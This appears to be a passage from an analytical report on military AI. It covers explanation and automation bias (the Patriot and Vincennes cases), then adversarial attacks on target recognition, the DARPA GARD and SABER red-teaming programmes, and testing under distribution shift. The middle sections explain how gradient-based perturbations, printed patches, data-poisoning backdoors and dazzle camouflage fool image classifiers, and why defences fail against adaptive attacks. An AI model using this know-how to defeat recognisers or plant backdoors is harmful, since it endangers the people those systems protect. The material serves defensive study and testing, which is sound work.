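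It is hard to measure how well people understand a system, even in a game. Researchers usually ask people to predict the system's next action and count the correct answers. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues argue that this can mislead, and they tried an alternative called Loss in Value with 69 participants. It penalises a wrong prediction according to how much worse the predicted action was than the system's actual choice, by the system's own estimate.

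### Letting users give advice

Berkeley's team also let users give its driving software advice as written rules. The software changed its behaviour to match, so users could supply knowledge that the training data lacked. Turek reports that advice made the simulated cars safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone.

Some of the extra trust was probably deserved, because the cars drove better, but people may also trust a system more simply because it obeys them. The result does not show whether users got better at noticing the car's remaining mistakes. For a military operator, the more useful part is being able to correct a fault without waiting for an engineer, provided that somebody tests the new rule before the system goes back into the field.

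### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People working with the model were no more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw only the model's confidence. The invented table above shows the same pattern.

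In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had about 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at catching its large mistakes on unusual apartments, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them from the unusual features.

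The best evidence on the other side comes from five maze experiments with 731 people. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations made people less likely to accept the system's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. The benefit disappeared if the maze was easy or if checking the explanation took as much work as solving the maze. This would explain much of the disagreement between the studies. A person can check a highlighted route through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but a heat map over a blurred thermal image does not help an operator see whether the object is a tank or a tractor. A second picture from a different sensor would probably help more.

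Practice at finding an AI system's faults does not reliably teach people when to rely on it. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) gave 234 people a debugging exercise and then an AI system that judged whether a reviewer was writing from real experience. The exercise did not improve their estimates of the system's performance or lead them to rely on it appropriately. Oregon State's assessors did much better at a comparable activity. One likely reason is that they knew the game and could recognise a bad move, whereas most people cannot tell a fake review from a real one. If so, explanations will help experienced image analysts more than newly trained operators.

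Studies by the National Intelligence University (NIU, 2023) found that the format of an AI's recommendations and people's self-assessed expertise, which can differ from their actual expertise, both influence their decisions. The layout of a targeting screen is therefore a safety concern.

### Automation bias in experiments and in Iraq

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should have prompted doubt. Horowitz and Kahn studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a human or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

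The participants were members of the public. Their knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned, so people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways. Still, the curve suggests that short familiarisation courses carry a risk, because an hour on what AI can do could move a sceptical soldier into the group that trusts it too readily.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery received no friendly identification signal from it. In April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

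The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, and that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The US Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which made sense against heavy missile attacks but not in a sky full of friendly aircraft, and called for more operator control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the cases, blamed uncritical trust in automation and known faults that the Army had not dealt with.

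Engineers had written Patriot's classification rules, rather than training a neural network, and could have explained every one. An operator who saw "missile, because of its speed and angle of descent" might have become suspicious or found the label more convincing. Knowing beforehand that the rules often mistook aircraft for missiles would have been more useful than that explanation.

The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, does a job similar to Patriot's, but its crews operate it differently. In *Army of None* (2018), the analyst Paul Scharre describes how Aegis captains choose among several levels of automation and set rules in advance for which threats the system may engage, and how. Crews keep fully automatic fire for extreme situations. Scharre and Hawley see Aegis crews as taking a more active role than the Army had taught its Patriot crews to take. The comparison is imperfect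 because a ship's crew is larger and the Navy usually defends less crowded airspace.

In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which used the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) quotes a source attributing the disaster to overconfidence in the system and a poor interface. But the ship's recordings showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. This makes the case an odd example of automation bias. The crew would have done better to believe the system on that point, and teaching them to trust machines less in general would not have saved the airliner.

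### Must a weapon be able to explain itself?

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, cites both as treating explainability as a factor in responsible use. But the Red Cross proposal is about a weapon's effects, which a commander may be able to explain without knowing what happens inside its neural network. The Pentagon's "relevant personnel" could be engineers. Neither text clearly requires an explanation for the operator at the moment of firing.

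The argument for that stronger demand has three premises. To use a weapon lawfully, a commander must be able to foresee what it will do. Nobody can foresee what an opaque weapon will do. Explanations would give the weapon's users that foresight.

Wood broadly accepts the first premise and calls predictability "the critical value". He adds that the debate does not affect autonomous weapons without AI, such as the guns that defend ships against missiles, because their users only need to know when the weapons' simple criteria will fail.

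Wood rejects the second premise by comparing AI to military dogs. No handler can read a dog's mind, but a good handler can tell when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, but that explaining them to a stranger would not help much because the stranger would have no baseline for comparison. He therefore wants each AI system to have a dedicated handler who trains with it, which he thinks matters far more than explanations.

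The Amidar agent is a good reason to doubt the analogy with dogs. It behaved sensibly in front of people who knew it well, then failed when they marked a patch of the board as already visited. A handler's intuition about dogs rests on a long shared history and on similarities between mammals, neither of which applies to a neural network. A software update could also change the system overnight. Besides familiarity, Wood relies on developers to test their systems thoroughly and look hard for problems, so his reply to the second premise depends on the quality of those tests.

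Wood's case against the third premise is better. Nobody can read an explanation from a weapon that operates without supervision, and a list prepared beforehand of everything the weapon might encounter would be too long to use. When a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one may take longer to read than the engagement lasts. He repeats Rudin's example of a network that produced nearly identical heat maps to explain why a picture showed a husky and why the same picture showed a flute. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that some common explanation tools can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the predicted outcome.

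Wood also worries that commanders would treat explainability as a formality. They might assign a system to someone trained on a different one, assuming the explanations will make up for the missing training. The experiments with wrong advice support this concern because they show that an explanation can make people more likely to accept advice without improving their judgement.

But Wood goes too far when he concludes that the value of explanations is "not on the battlefield" but in "design and troubleshooting labs". The Charles River and Oregon State experiments are both evidence against this. Their participants were users, not engineers, and explanations helped the Charles River players decide when to use their AI helper. Wood could answer that this happened in training, before any deployment, and he does allow that explanations might supplement a strong team. The remaining disagreement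 would then be about timing. There is experimental support for requiring that future operators be taught during training how a weapon tends to behave and why, but very little for requiring an explanation of each shot as it happens.

### Who needs which explanation

Most operators need to know before a mission the conditions under which a system fails, and they need a signal during the mission when those conditions occur. A Patriot crew, for example, could have benefited from a warning that the system often labelled aircraft descending towards the battery as missiles. If the system also explains individual decisions, each explanation should point to something the operator has time to check.

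Commanders decide whether to send the system and how much freedom to give it. To do that, they need error rates for the terrain, weather and enemy they expect, and a statement of which combinations nobody has tested. A heat map explaining how the system classified one vehicle doesn't provide this. Commanders also need to know how often operators accept the system's mistakes, because a supervisor who approves everything adds no protection.

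Testers have gained the most from explanation research so far, because they have time, can repeat a case with one detail changed, and know the right answer. Turek reports that a Carnegie Mellon tool helped people identify classifiers that an attacker had corrupted during training, and that people using it did better than the automated detectors of the time. Berkeley's team compared the evidence behind a new classification with the evidence from training and used the comparison to correct some mistakes, which raised accuracy on a set of similar aircraft types from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. Oregon State's review procedure is another example of explanation research that helps testers.

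Investigators cannot assume, as Wood does, that everyone involved acted in good faith. They need the original sensor data, the exact version of the model, the system's outputs and a record of what the operator saw and did, so that they can rerun the case and test whether a different input would have changed the result. A plausible explanation that the system generated at the time is weaker evidence, because it may not reflect how the system reached its output. Investigators could use the *Vincennes* recordings to distinguish what Aegis had measured from what the crew believed, even though the recordings contained no explanation.

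## How well can target recognition withstand deliberate deception?

An operator who knows a recogniser's usual mistakes can still be misled by new ones that an enemy causes. In laboratory tests, attackers easily mislead undefended image recognition, and most published defences fail once the attacker takes them into account. Researchers have published almost no field tests, so it is much less clear how often such attacks would work against a deployed weapon.

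### Why small changes can flip a label

The simplest classifier is a single weighted sum of its inputs, s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the average absolute weight is 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. No input moves by more than one per cent of its range, but every change pushes the score the same way. The total shift is

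Σᵢ |wᵢ| × 0.01 = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

If the score is the margin by which "tank" beats "truck", and that margin was 0.8, the label flips.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If the weights are all equal in magnitude and each input moves up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's. The gap widens with larger pictures because the attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the shift from noise grows only with the square root of that number. A recogniser that works well despite dust and a grainy camera may therefore still be easy to fool.

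In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that small changes to a picture can fool a neural network because many networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly close to any given picture. An attacker can use the same gradient that produces a saliency map to find which way to change each pixel. Near-linearity is probably not the full explanation. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network mislabelled them, kept the wrong labels, and trained a new network on the result. The new network did far better than guessing on ordinary pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell the classes apart, although people cannot see them.

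### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training shows the network altered pictures while it learns. Madry and colleagues at MIT gave it its standard form in 2017:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y its correct label, δ the alteration, ε the largest alteration allowed, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part searches for the alteration that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to make that loss small. The software can't find the exact worst case, so it approximates it in a series of small steps for every picture, which makes training slow. In one experiment on a large set of photographs, one pass through the data took 32 hours on ten graphics processors.

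Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit. The usual test set, CIFAR-10, consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, and the attacker may change each colour value by about 3 per cent of its range. Madry's group reached about 46 per cent. In 2024, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached about 74 per cent against a stronger test attack. Their network scored about 94 per cent on unaltered pictures. They estimated that with more data and computing power, robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. People also score about 90 per cent, because some of the altered pictures no longer look like what they originally showed.

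After seven years of work, a network with every advantage still misclassified one in four tiny pictures, and that figure holds only for the kind of alteration used in training. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for research proposals, describes adversarial training as a promising defence but warns that attacks based on a different measure of the size of a change still succeed.

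### What a certificate promises

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that adversarial training cannot, since a better attack may exist against a network trained that way. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. A small alteration to the original picture only slightly changes which noisy copies the software is likely to produce, so a label with a large majority remains the most common.

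Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out in 2019 exactly how far the guarantee reaches. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of the noisy copies (more than half) get the top label, no alteration smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64.

That number is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. In a colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels, an attacker who spreads a change of 0.64 evenly can move each value by about a sixth of one step on the usual 256-step scale. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, well outside the guarantee, so a certificate of this kind does not protect against a printed pattern on a truck's roof.

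The certificate guarantees that the label will not change, not that it is right, so a recogniser can be certified even when it calls a tractor a tank. Each certificate covers only one picture, and because the software estimates p from a sample, there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. It is also hard to run a network thousands of times per picture on a small drone's computer. On ImageNet, a large set of ordinary photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label for 49 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.5.

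Other researchers have designed defenses with provable guarantees against patches. One approach classifies many small windows of a picture separately and combines the results by vote, since a patch of known size can only touch a limited number of windows. This works for naming one object in a picture. For detectors, which must also find the objects, DetectorGuard provably raises an alarm when a patch hides an object, but it does not restore the missing detection.

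### Patches and poisoned data

An enemy usually can't edit a drone's video, but can change what its camera sees. One way is to use a physical patch, a printed pattern designed by computer to mislead a detector and placed on or near an object. The attacker can use any colours inside the patch but can't change anything outside it, and the pattern has to work despite printing, changing light and a moving camera. The patch can still cause detection errors beyond its edges, because detectors use an object's surroundings to identify it.

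Data poisoning happens before the drone flies. The attacker gets misleading examples into the training data, either to worsen the network overall or to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it fail when a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because the test pictures don't contain the trigger. The US National Academies, reviewing the testing of air force AI, call backdoors particularly insidious because the labels on the poisoned examples can be correct. They add that an enemy might not need to break into a computer, since camouflage or deception in front of the sensors that gather training data could be enough.

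### What GARD set out to do

DARPA planned GARD as a four-year programme starting in December 2019. Defences at the time mostly stopped particular attacks, and researchers then found new attacks that defeated them. DARPA wanted a theory of why learned models are vulnerable, defences that would work against whole classes of attack, and a realistic way to test them. Teams had to work on still images and also on sound or video.

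The work was basic research. DARPA excluded military data sets, attacks on military systems, and the ordinary cybersecurity of systems that contain AI. Teams could use only published attacks to develop their defences, and an organisation that built defences could not also build the testbed.

University groups did much of the research. Johns Hopkins and Maryland worked together on patches, and Georgia Tech led a team with Intel. DARPA's *GARD* page also names the University of Chicago among the five organisations that produced the programme's public tools. These tools, which later went to the Pentagon's AI office, are GARD's most visible product:

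- Armory is a testbed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks in set scenarios and can repeat the test exactly.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences. It existed before GARD, which extended it, and Armory takes many of its attacks from it.
- APRICOT is a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. According to *APRICOT* (2019), its creators designed the patches to make three detectors report objects of ten kinds that were not there.
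- Google's Self-Study repository contains defences that researchers already know to be broken, so that others can practise finding out why.

DARPA also set numerical targets. The main score was the share of lost accuracy that a new defence recovers, (M − P) / (N − P), where N is the accuracy without an attack, P is the accuracy under attack with no defence, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence. For pictures, DARPA wanted more than 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. Another score, (M − P) / (B − P), compared the new defence with an existing one, where B is the existing defence's accuracy under attack. The final target for this score was 3. DARPA's page on the programme lists the tools but no scores against these targets.

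### Results with and without a defence

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that Johns Hopkins and Maryland built with GARD funding. A separate network looks for patches in the image and marks their pixels. A second step extends the marked area to a full square, which the software blacks out before the image reaches the detector. The second step provably covers the whole patch if the first marking is accurate enough, but that accuracy is not guaranteed.

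Liu and colleagues tested it on xView, a public set of overhead images, so the results are more relevant to drones than most. The figures are mean average precision, a score out of 100 that goes up with correct detections and down with false ones. The patch is 100 pixels square.

| Defence | No patch | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
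| Adversarial training | 22.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| JPEG compression | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 19.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| Segment and Complete | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

One patch cut the undefended detector's score by four fifths. Adversarial training recovered little of the loss and made the detector worse on clean pictures. Segment and Complete did not lower the score on clean pictures and recovered 0.77 of the loss by DARPA's main formula, which would meet the second-phase target but not the third. The comparison is rough because DARPA wanted targets met across random samples, and these figures are averages. Segment and Complete scores nearly 9 by the companion formula, three times the final target, but only because adversarial training was such a weak baseline.

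The test gave the defence some advantages that an enemy would not. Each picture contained only one patch, and the patch sizes were among those given to the software in advance. The defence coped with circles, triangles and other shapes, but did less well against fainter patches, which are harder to find. Even without a patch, the detector's score of 27.2 is poor.

The results were different for photographs of printed patches. On a subset of 138 photographs from APRICOT, the undefended detector reported the object that the attacker wanted in 11 cases (7.97 per cent), and Segment and Complete cut this to 3 (2.17 per cent). Even without the defence, the patches, which were designed for use against similar detectors but not this one, failed to produce the intended object more than nine times out of ten. The measure does not count real objects that the detector missed because of the patch, so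 the total damage may have been greater.

### Why published defences keep failing

The JPEG row in the table is typical. Compressing the picture seems to restore more than half of the detector's score because it removes the fine detail the patch depends on, but most of that benefit disappears once the attacker designs a patch to withstand compression.

Many defences work by accident in this way. They add a step, such as compression, rounding or randomness, through which the standard attack cannot calculate a useful gradient. The attack then fails although the network is as fragile as before, and the defence's designers wrongly conclude that it has become robust. An attacker can recover a useful gradient by replacing the added step with a smooth approximation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied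 on this effect. They broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, although most of the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

Researchers also usually test the defences they invented themselves, and they have little incentive to strengthen the attack because doing so can only make their results worse. Bruce Draper, who ran DARPA's GARD programme, compared the field with cryptography, where people trust a cipher only after outsiders have tried to break it. DARPA (2021) reported that developers often expected a defence to work against many attacks and then found that it failed against small variations of those attacks.

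Segment and Complete is better than most in this respect, because Liu and colleagues attacked the whole system, including the network that looks for patches. They also trained that network against the worst patches they could find, using the same kind of min-max problem as adversarial training. Under an adaptive attack, this training raised the score on ordinary photographs from 18.7, barely above the undefended 14.4, to 40.5. However, their adaptive attack was only the strongest they found themselves, and others may find a stronger one.

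### The case that the threat is exaggerated

These papers often assume that the attacker knows every weight in the network, controls exactly what reaches it, and can try again as many times as necessary. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the Pentagon, examined attacks meant to hide objects from military AI. It found many of them infeasible in operations because they required too much knowledge of the target system or an impractical way of reaching it. Older methods of hiding could be cheaper and more effective. RAND also noted that combining several sensors reduces the risk further, since a pattern that fools a camera need not fool a radar.

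According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematically designed input. An enemy with access to the computers could, for example, replace the model file instead of painting deceptive patterns on objects.

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025), an Army lieutenant colonel who manages a new DARPA programme, told prospective bidders for it that adversarial attacks had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Sceptics can fairly cite this, though Bastian drew a different conclusion. His slides also point out that nobody had a team, a test range or a procedure for trying such attacks on military systems, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that the attacks don't work.

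The knowledge requirement may also be less of an obstacle in war than it seems. The enemy recovers crashed drones, sometimes with the model still on board. Developers often start from public detectors, and an attack designed on one network sometimes works on a related one, as it did in those 11 APRICOT photographs. An 8 per cent success rate is useless for protecting one particular tank but might be worth having for an army with thousands of cheap printed sheets. The RAND study dealt with hiding things, but an enemy may prefer to create false targets that use up missiles, or to provoke an attack on civilians, and neither requires the detector to miss anything.

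### SABER and its red team

SABER is DARPA's attempt to settle the matter by experiment. Bastian hypothesizes that a red team, a group that plays the enemy, will assess battlefield AI more effectively if it can combine physical tricks, adversarial inputs, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. GARD studied models on public data, whereas SABER's red team takes finished vehicles and attacks any part of the chain from the scene and the sensors to the data links and the model. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An attack still counts only if it makes the AI perform badly, so just jamming a radio or crashing a computer isn't enough.

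The plan has two exercises of nine months, each with four experiments. In one, a ground vehicle drives itself across country while the red team tries to slow it down. In the other, a drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions without a human pilot and the red team tries to make them fail. DARPA scores the red team by

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. A higher R means a better red team. R should be 20 per cent above its starting value by the third experiment and 40 per cent above it by the fourth.

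This measure can rise without the attacks doing any more harm. Suppose the weights are equal, and the red team first cuts the vehicle's speed by a fifth (P = 0.8) at full time and cost (T = C = 1). If it later achieves the same cut with 0.6 of the time and cost, R rises from 1.07 to 1.5, an increase of 40 per cent. Faster, cheaper attacks do matter to an enemy, but a commander would want to see P by itself. The hypothesis also compares a team that has the tools with one that doesn't, whereas R compares the team with its own earlier performance, so some of any improvement will come from getting to know the vehicle.

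No SABER results appear to be public as of October 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract and said its field tests were still to come. DARPA wrote on its *SABER* page in 2025 that the programme would assess systems that could enter service within one to three years. On the present schedule, some of these systems may be in use before the red team finishes assessing them.

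### Tyres, stripes and decoys

Armies also deceive image recognition with readily available materials such as tyres and paint. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid over their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings would make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane (The Defense Post, 2024). In June 2026, as Ukraine stepped up its use of AI-assisted drones against supply vehicles, Russian vehicles appeared painted with vivid stripes. Todd Humphreys, director of the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, explains in the laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes a vehicle unlike anything in the classifier's training pictures. Neither source measures how many aircraft or trucks these methods saved.

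By a strict definition these are adversarial examples too. DARPA's statement that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operations makes sense only for designed attacks, in which a computer searches for the pattern. Covering a plane with tyres requires no knowledge of the enemy's network and may work on several networks at once, but it can only make the plane look unfamiliar, not like something specific. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because the drone's makers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. The painters can then change the stripes. The side that adapts faster has the advantage, and repainting may well take less time than collecting pictures, retraining, testing and updating every drone.

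Decoys are harder to counter than designed patches. A good inflatable tank fools both the network and a person because it looks like a tank. Adversarial training and patch detectors cannot help, because the image contains nothing odd to resist or remove. Only different information can expose the decoy, such as a heat reading that shows a cold engine or a second view from the side. A designed patch may fool the network completely while a person who glances at the video sees a truck with a strange poster on it, so human review is a safeguard against patches if the operator has time.

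When a drone fails to recognise a truck, its owners may not be able to tell whether the cause was paint, a patch, poisoned data or an ordinary error. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, treats this uncertainty as a danger in itself. From five invented scenarios, it concludes that states could mistake a malfunction for an attack, or the reverse, and that attacks on AI may favour the side that strikes first. The scenarios do not show how likely these outcomes are, but the confusion is plausible because trained networks often fail in unfamiliar conditions without enemy interference.

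## How much does a good test result say about performance in war?

An image recogniser can pass all its developers' tests and still do badly as soon as it is used in war, even if the enemy does nothing to deceive it. The usual reason is that wartime images rarely resemble the training data, a problem called distribution shift. Developers normally train a model on part of one image collection and test it on the rest, so an ordinary test score measures how well the model handles images similar to those it was trained on.

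### What can change between the test and the war

A model learns from pictures, x, and their correct labels, y. Statisticians treat these pairs as draws from a joint distribution, P(x, y), which war can change in several ways.

The pictures may change while the labels keep their meaning. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Snow, dust on the lens, a new camera, a higher flight path or a metal cage welded over a turret all change the picture of a tank, but the correct label is still "tank".

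The mix of objects may change too. Suppose the drone's recogniser correctly labels 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly labels 2 per cent of other vehicles as tanks. On a test range where half the vehicles are tanks, 98 per cent of its "tank" reports are right. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, only 32 per cent are right, even though the recogniser's error rates for tanks and other vehicles are the same as before.

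The correct label for an image can change. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks and repair the ones they capture, so an identical image can show an enemy vehicle one week and a friendly one the next. The system may also encounter objects it has no label for, such as the combine harvester that the drone flew over. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs catch only some of these.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a subtler problem. Developers might train a targeting model on pictures from many climates but check it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing, even though the training data included tropical pictures. This case is hypothetical and has no measurements behind it, but it resembles common practice. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition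 for Drones*, the US Army trains its target recognition models on imagery from a range of environments and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground, in the Arizona desert. A good result there would not show how well the models work over other terrain.

### How far accuracy falls

Scores can fall even when researchers carefully repeat a test with new data. In 2019, Recht and colleagues at Berkeley collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on them.

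Satellite pictures give a clearer example of a shift in time and place. In the WILDS benchmark (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use from pictures taken before 2013. On other pictures from the same years, it scored 59.7 per cent on average and no lower than about 58 per cent in any region of the world. On pictures from 2016 or later, it scored 53.0 per cent on average but only 32.3 per cent in Africa, a drop that a commander who saw only the average would have missed. Part of that drop came from harder pictures, because a network trained on some of the later images still scored only 48.6 per cent in its worst region. The difference between 48.6 and 32.3 per cent, about 16 points, is due to the shift itself.

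Bad weather and poor images similarly reduce performance. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues at the University of Tübingen added artificial fog, snow, blur and noise to street scenes. In the worst cases, object detectors kept only 30 to 60 per cent of their original performance. Artificial fog only roughly resembles real fog, so these figures indicate a risk but don't predict how much performance would fall in real weather.

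The largest drop came in Shaya's radar tests, where accuracy fell by three quarters in new scenes. A US Air Force experiment had a similar result when the sensor changed, according to 2021 remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, reported by Defense One. The software had learned to find a missile from an oblique angle. With data from another sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, while its own confidence suggested 90 per cent. Simpson gave no sample size, so the gap between the two figures matters more than their exact values.

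Test scores are still useful for choosing between models. Miller and colleagues compared many networks in 2021 and found that, on most of the shifts they studied, networks with better ordinary scores also tended to do better on the changed data, although each did worse there than its ordinary score suggested. One exception is Shaya's vehicle-only network, which did worse on the standard test but better in new scenes.

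### Do general-purpose models solve it?

A foundation model is trained on huge, varied data before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Because that data covers more situations, the model should encounter fewer that its training didn't cover.

The early results supported this. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures. It scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet, the same as an older network trained on ImageNet itself. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, the older network's score fell to 32.6 per cent, while CLIP's fell only to 72.3 per cent.

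On the satellite pictures of land use from WILDS, however, CLIP scored only about 20 per cent before it had trained on any of them, in a 2023 test by Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon. After further training it scored about 68 per cent on pictures from familiar years and about 40 per cent in the worst region in later years. The 40 per cent is better than the 32 per cent of 2021, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures remained.

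Newer models are much stronger at most tasks, and some are trained specifically on satellite data. PANGAEA, a 2024 comparison of these satellite models, found that they did not consistently beat ordinary networks trained for the task at hand. Foundation models are also hard to test fairly. Nobody outside the developer knows exactly which pictures a model was trained on, so a public test set may include some of them. The pictures that matter most to an army, those of an enemy's newest vehicle, will not have been on the internet for a model to train on.

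### How many clean trials are enough?

Accuracy of 95 per cent can be measured with a few hundred pictures. Rare failures need far more. Suppose each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

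(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996.

| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Whether an error rate of 1 in 100 is good enough depends on how often the system is used. If a fleet of drones examines 10,000 civilian vehicles a day, that rate means 100 mistakes a day, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one.

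To support a failure rate below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 trials if there are no failures, 473 if there is one and 628 if there are two. They must set the number of trials beforehand, because testers who stop as soon as the figures look good will pass too many bad systems. A test with no failures also cannot show whether a system is good or very good. A recogniser that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure, and one that fails once in 200 has a 22 per cent chance.

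RAND's Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Armies have long accepted missiles after far fewer firings, partly because engineers understand why a rocket motor fails and can test its parts separately under more heat and pressure than they will meet in service. Engineers have no comparable theory of which pictures a neural network will get wrong.

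Retraining makes this problem worse. Once engineers retrain a recogniser to identify striped trucks, its earlier error-free trials are evidence about a different model. They can test the new model on stored pictures in an afternoon, but those pictures show last month's vehicles. If the enemy repaints every few weeks, engineers cannot run 30,000 new trials for each update.

### Why trials in the field are worth less than they seem

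The formula requires independent trials, and drone footage rarely provides them. Thirty seconds of video contain about 900 frames of the same tank in the same light. If the network recognises the tank in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next, so 900 correct frames are closer to one trial than to 900.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If testers collect n results in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the results are worth about

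n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a drone labels 30 vehicles on each of ten flights, 300 in all, without an error. With a correlation of 0.5 within each flight, those 300 labels are worth about 19. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 15 per cent instead of 1. The correlation in this example is invented, and testers cannot estimate it from a trial in which nothing went wrong. They have to get it from earlier trials or assume it.

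The formula also requires the test to have the same mix of conditions as the war. If a recogniser fails on 0.5 per cent of vehicles in desert and 8 per cent in woodland, the overall rate depends on where it goes:

| | Share in desert | Share in woodland | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 90% | 10% | 1.25% |
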